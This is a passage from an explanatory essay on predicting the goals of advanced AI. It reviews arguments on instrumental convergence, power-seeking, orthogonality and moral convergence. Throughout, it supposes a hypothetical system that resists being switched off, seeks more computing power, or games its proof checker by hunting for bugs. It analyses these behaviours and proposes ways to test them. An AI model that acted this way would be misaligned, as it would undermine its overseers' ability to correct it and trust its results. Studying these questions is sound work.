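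The result also requires that the agent act optimally and always know which state it is in, and that the world have a finite number of states. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the requirement of optimal action by extending the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that bring about different outcomes when someone changes their goal. If the mathematics system chose its best end state only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one of the four at random, it would still be more likely to continue than to stop under 18 of the 24 arrangements. But the result would not apply to a system that had learned to stop whenever asked, whatever its other goals, because changing those goals would not change whether it stopped when asked.

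The most doubtful step is from counting goals to predicting what a real system will do. The 24 arrangements are not equally likely, because the engineers choose the training and would prefer a system that lets them switch it off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power, and only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

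Belrose and Pope's objection to counting goals also has some force here. If the list of end states included three ways of being off, depending on who pressed the button, the count would favor neither stopping nor continuing. Turner and colleagues can reply that the environment determines the list of states, and that a system can do nothing more once it is off, whoever pressed the button. This is a good reply if the system's goal is about the work it could still do, but some goals might be about who presses the button.

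### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between what would benefit an agent and what the agent has reason to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most don't try to become one because trying would take years and probably fail. Similarly, an AI might benefit from having more computing power without having reason to seek it. If a superintelligence wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery.

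Gallow then asks what can be predicted about an agent whose desires are random. He gives each possible outcome an independent random score, with the same average for all outcomes. If the agent must choose between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is more likely to prefer some than others, and Gallow finds three general tendencies.

The agent tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance. If an action leads to outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the spread of values that the agent might place on it is proportional to

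√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

If an agent's scores for different outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the average score of an action that leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability varies half as much as the score of an action with a certain result. Averaging makes a very high score less likely, just as four dice rarely all show a six. If the agent picks the highest-scoring action from two certain ones and this uncertain one, it picks each certain action about 36 per cent of the time and the uncertain one about 28 per cent.

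An agent with random desires also tends to keep those desires, at least in many simple decisions, and to prefer actions that leave it more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten different prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent will usually wait.

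Gallow does not find a general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He describes a game in which an agent that prefers more choices would risk its life. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will usually prefer to pull it. This shows that wanting choices is different from wanting to survive, but the game is unusual because only players who risk death get further choices. In most real situations, a system that stays on has more choices than one that is off.

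His finding about pairs of actions is also compatible with instrumental convergence. Suppose the mathematics system has ten possible plans for the year, and nine of them begin with obtaining more computing power. If its desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but there is a nine in ten chance that its preferred plan begins with obtaining computing power. Gallow's example of the prizes works in the same way. It is still disputed whether resources and survival make more plans possible than they rule out, and the answer depends on the world as well as on rationality.

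Another difference is that Turner and colleagues assign value only to states, while Gallow lets the agent care about everything that happens, including its own actions. A system that loved calculating the digits of pi might dislike stopping to build a larger computer, even if that computer would eventually produce more digits. Developers already train models to care about conduct, such as not deceiving users, so forecasts that consider only outcomes could be badly wrong about these models.

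Gallow concludes that the three tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's later claim that existential catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligence. A tendency can also make an action more likely without making it likely. If people choose a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either. Gallow has since told critics to challenge his way of spreading probability over desires, and asked what they would use instead. Evidence about the goals that training produces would be a better answer than any formula.

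Other philosophers question other parts of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. One natural account is that the action makes success more likely, but that depends on which alternative it is compared with. Asking for more computing time could make a proof more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than starting work at once would. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

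### The same means for different purposes

If the mathematics system requested more computing time and tried to avoid being switched off, its engineers would learn something about how it plans. They would learn nothing about whether its goal is truth or the checker's acceptance, because both goals would give it the same reasons to do these things.

An observer could distinguish the two goals only by how the system used the extra computing time. A system pursuing truth might check its old proofs, while one pursuing acceptance might search for bugs in the checker. Even this evidence could mislead, since a system pursuing truth would also have reason to look for the bugs. On a larger scale, an agent with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of computing digits of pi might both build power stations for years before an observer could tell them apart.

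Instrumental convergence may still help predict what such a system would think about. A patient agent with a demanding goal would have reason to study energy, computer hardware, its own weaknesses and the intentions of anyone who could stop it. These would be likely subjects for the free week, whatever the final goal. The forecast is weaker for a system that acts mostly from habit or curiosity. When Szeider gave models no task, none asked for more capabilities, perhaps because they had no lasting goal that more capabilities would serve.

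### Whether intelligence can serve any goal

A forecaster could say more if intelligence itself led to certain final goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that intelligence restricts them very little. Because the literal version of the orthogonality thesis is false, he defends a limited version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are impossibly complex. An agent that wants to be stupid is unlikely to remain intelligent, and an agent could hardly function if it needed twenty years to read its goal each time it checked.

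He begins with theoretical agents that can maximise any reward signal. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. If AIXI were given some goal G, it could try to design an agent that pursued G in the real world. Someone who thinks no such agent can exist must believe that AIXI would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it had a million years, vast resources and a strong wish to succeed.

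For AI at a human level of ability, Armstrong points to the range of goals that people have, from those of saints to serial killers. An AI could go beyond this range by treating an instrumental goal as final. People will file papers or assemble cars all day for money, and a designer could build a similar arrangement into one system, where a simple part rewards an intelligent part for its work.

His best argument about superintelligence uses an oracle, an AI that accurately predicts the results of different actions. A human-level AI with a goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the best one for G. Together, the two would pursue G with superhuman foresight. Anyone who rejects this argument would have to explain why an AI could predict the results of actions only if it had particular goals of its own.

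The argument depends on whether the ability to predict and plan can be separated from the purpose it serves. Chess programs suggest that it can, at least within a game, since nobody expects a stronger program to adopt a different goal, such as feeding the hungry. An oracle that answers questions about everything might be harder to separate from its own aims, and Armstrong does not claim to prove that people could build one.

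Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it only covers which goals are possible, not how probable they are. Armstrong notes that the first advanced AIs will come from specific teams using specific methods, and that these teams will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but considers it fair to object that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. The thesis is therefore a reason not to infer good goals from high intelligence, but it is no reason to expect that a mathematics system will want to count sand.

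### Working out a complicated goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence would be more likely to become ethical than Bostrom thinks. His argument starts from how hard it is to specify a goal. An AI told to maximise paperclips would have to know whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left to use it. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out the details itself.

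Petersen argues that an agent can learn which version of a final goal is better by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well its beliefs and aims fit together. This is meant to answer the objection that any standard for comparing final goals would seem to be the agent's real final goal. People seem to work this way when they begin with a vague wish to be happy and gradually decide what kind of life that involves.

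Petersen next argues that coherence should extend over time. Suppose a woman does not care about pain she will feel on a Tuesday until Tuesday arrives. To save money, she books an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday, and she hires thugs to drag her there because she knows she will want to cancel. Petersen, following the philosopher Sharon Street, describes her as at war with herself. A coherent agent would instead treat its future self as a partner.

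For software, the boundary of the self is unclear. The mathematics system might have a thousand copies and then a redesigned successor, and cooperating with them would be much like cooperating with its future self. Petersen extends this cooperation back to the people who gave the system its goal. To decide what counts as a paperclip, a system told to make them would consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and would conclude that they wanted useful ones. Because the designers' aims are connected with other people's, the system would end up trying to reconcile everyone's aims, which Petersen thinks may be what ethical reasoning is.

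The step from understanding the designers' aims to sharing them is the weakest. Humans know why natural selection gave them a taste for sweetness, and they still drink diet cola. An AI could similarly work out why its makers wanted paperclips and not care. Petersen also discusses an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a ruler like Caligula could coherently want to maximise suffering. Petersen's answer depends on the agent recognising that there is no sharp boundary between itself and others, but a coherent Caligula might accept that and want everyone to suffer, including himself.

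Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, because so many of his claims have to be true together. Six independent claims, each 82 per cent likely, would give about the same figure. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to need no interpretation. The goal that the mathematics system's engineers fear most, "the checker outputs 1", needs almost no interpretation, unlike "true and important theorem", so his argument is least reassuring about that goal.

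### Discovering what is right

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral facts as it discovers mathematical facts, and then act on them. This also requires that intelligence is enough to find moral facts, that anyone who understands them wants to act on them, and that this desire outweighs the agent's other goals. Many moral realists would not accept all of these claims.

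Several people have proposed principles that an intelligent agent would have to follow. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who built on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and Mark Waser, who argued that any AI that starts with a few mild constraints would be drawn to certain moral systems. Armstrong replies that designers with other goals would try to prevent such a change, and the convergence would have to happen despite every such attempt. He adds that an AI that doesn't end up with the goal its designers wanted could just as easily end up with one of many other goals as with the moral one.

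Bostrom's reply is compatible with the existence of moral facts. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. An agent could have this skill to an extraordinary degree and still lack whatever else it takes to understand moral facts fully or be moved by them. We can't infer from this definition what real systems will be like, because the training that makes an AI good at planning might also give it a good understanding of morality. Language models already contain a great deal of information about what people consider right. It is harder to tell whether such knowledge would change an AI's goals.

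The philosopher Tim Mulgan explains on Oxford University Press's blog why this question matters even to people who doubt that values converge. He argues that an AI could be reliably friendly only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals that succeed or fail, and experiences that are pleasant or distressing. Such an AI would be the kind of rational agent that Kantians think comes to share the values of all other rational agents. A narrower machine might be extremely effective without this understanding, and so might keep whatever goal it started with.

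The argument depends on whether knowledge can change a rational agent's final goals. If it can, the friendliest AI might be the most open to abandoning its friendliness if it discovered a higher purpose in which humans don't matter. Mulgan concludes that trying to build a friendly superintelligence could leave people worse off than not trying to shape its goals. This is possible, but he gives no reason to think that such a purpose is likely to exist, and counting on a purpose that favoured humans would be just as speculative.

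Even a forecaster who was certain that advanced AIs would converge on the right morality would need to know what that morality is to predict their goals, and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give animals, future people and individual rights.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Since none of these arguments identifies the final goal of an unknown system, a forecaster can make safer claims by stating the conditions under which each prediction holds:

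| If the system… | Then it will probably… | Unless… |
|---|---|---|
| Has a lasting goal and plans far ahead | Avoid being switched off while it has work to do | A successor will do the work, or it also values obeying its developers |
| Has a goal that more resources would serve | Try to obtain them when they are cheap | It cares about staying within limits |
| Wants something small and soon | Do little beyond the task | It can keep checking its work at no cost |
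| Is a faithful copy of a particular person | Share many of that person's aims | Later changes alter them |
| Has designers who can reliably instil a goal | Pursue what they intended | They misunderstood what they wanted |

Each statement could be wrong, and researchers could test some of them on current systems. They could give one group of agents a goal lasting a single session and another a goal lasting months, then compare how often each group tried to prevent a shutdown. If the groups did not differ, the first row would lose much of its support, at least for systems of that kind.

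Conditions also help to turn uncertainty into a range of probabilities. Suppose the mathematics engineers think there is a 60 per cent chance that their system would resist being switched off if it had a lasting goal and planned far ahead, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. If they think it 40 per cent likely that the system meets this condition, the overall chance of resistance is

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27

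If the engineers can say only that the condition is between 20 and 60 per cent likely, the answer lies between 16 and 38 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that learning whether the system makes plans that last beyond its current task would narrow the range considerably, even if the engineers still had no idea what those plans were for.
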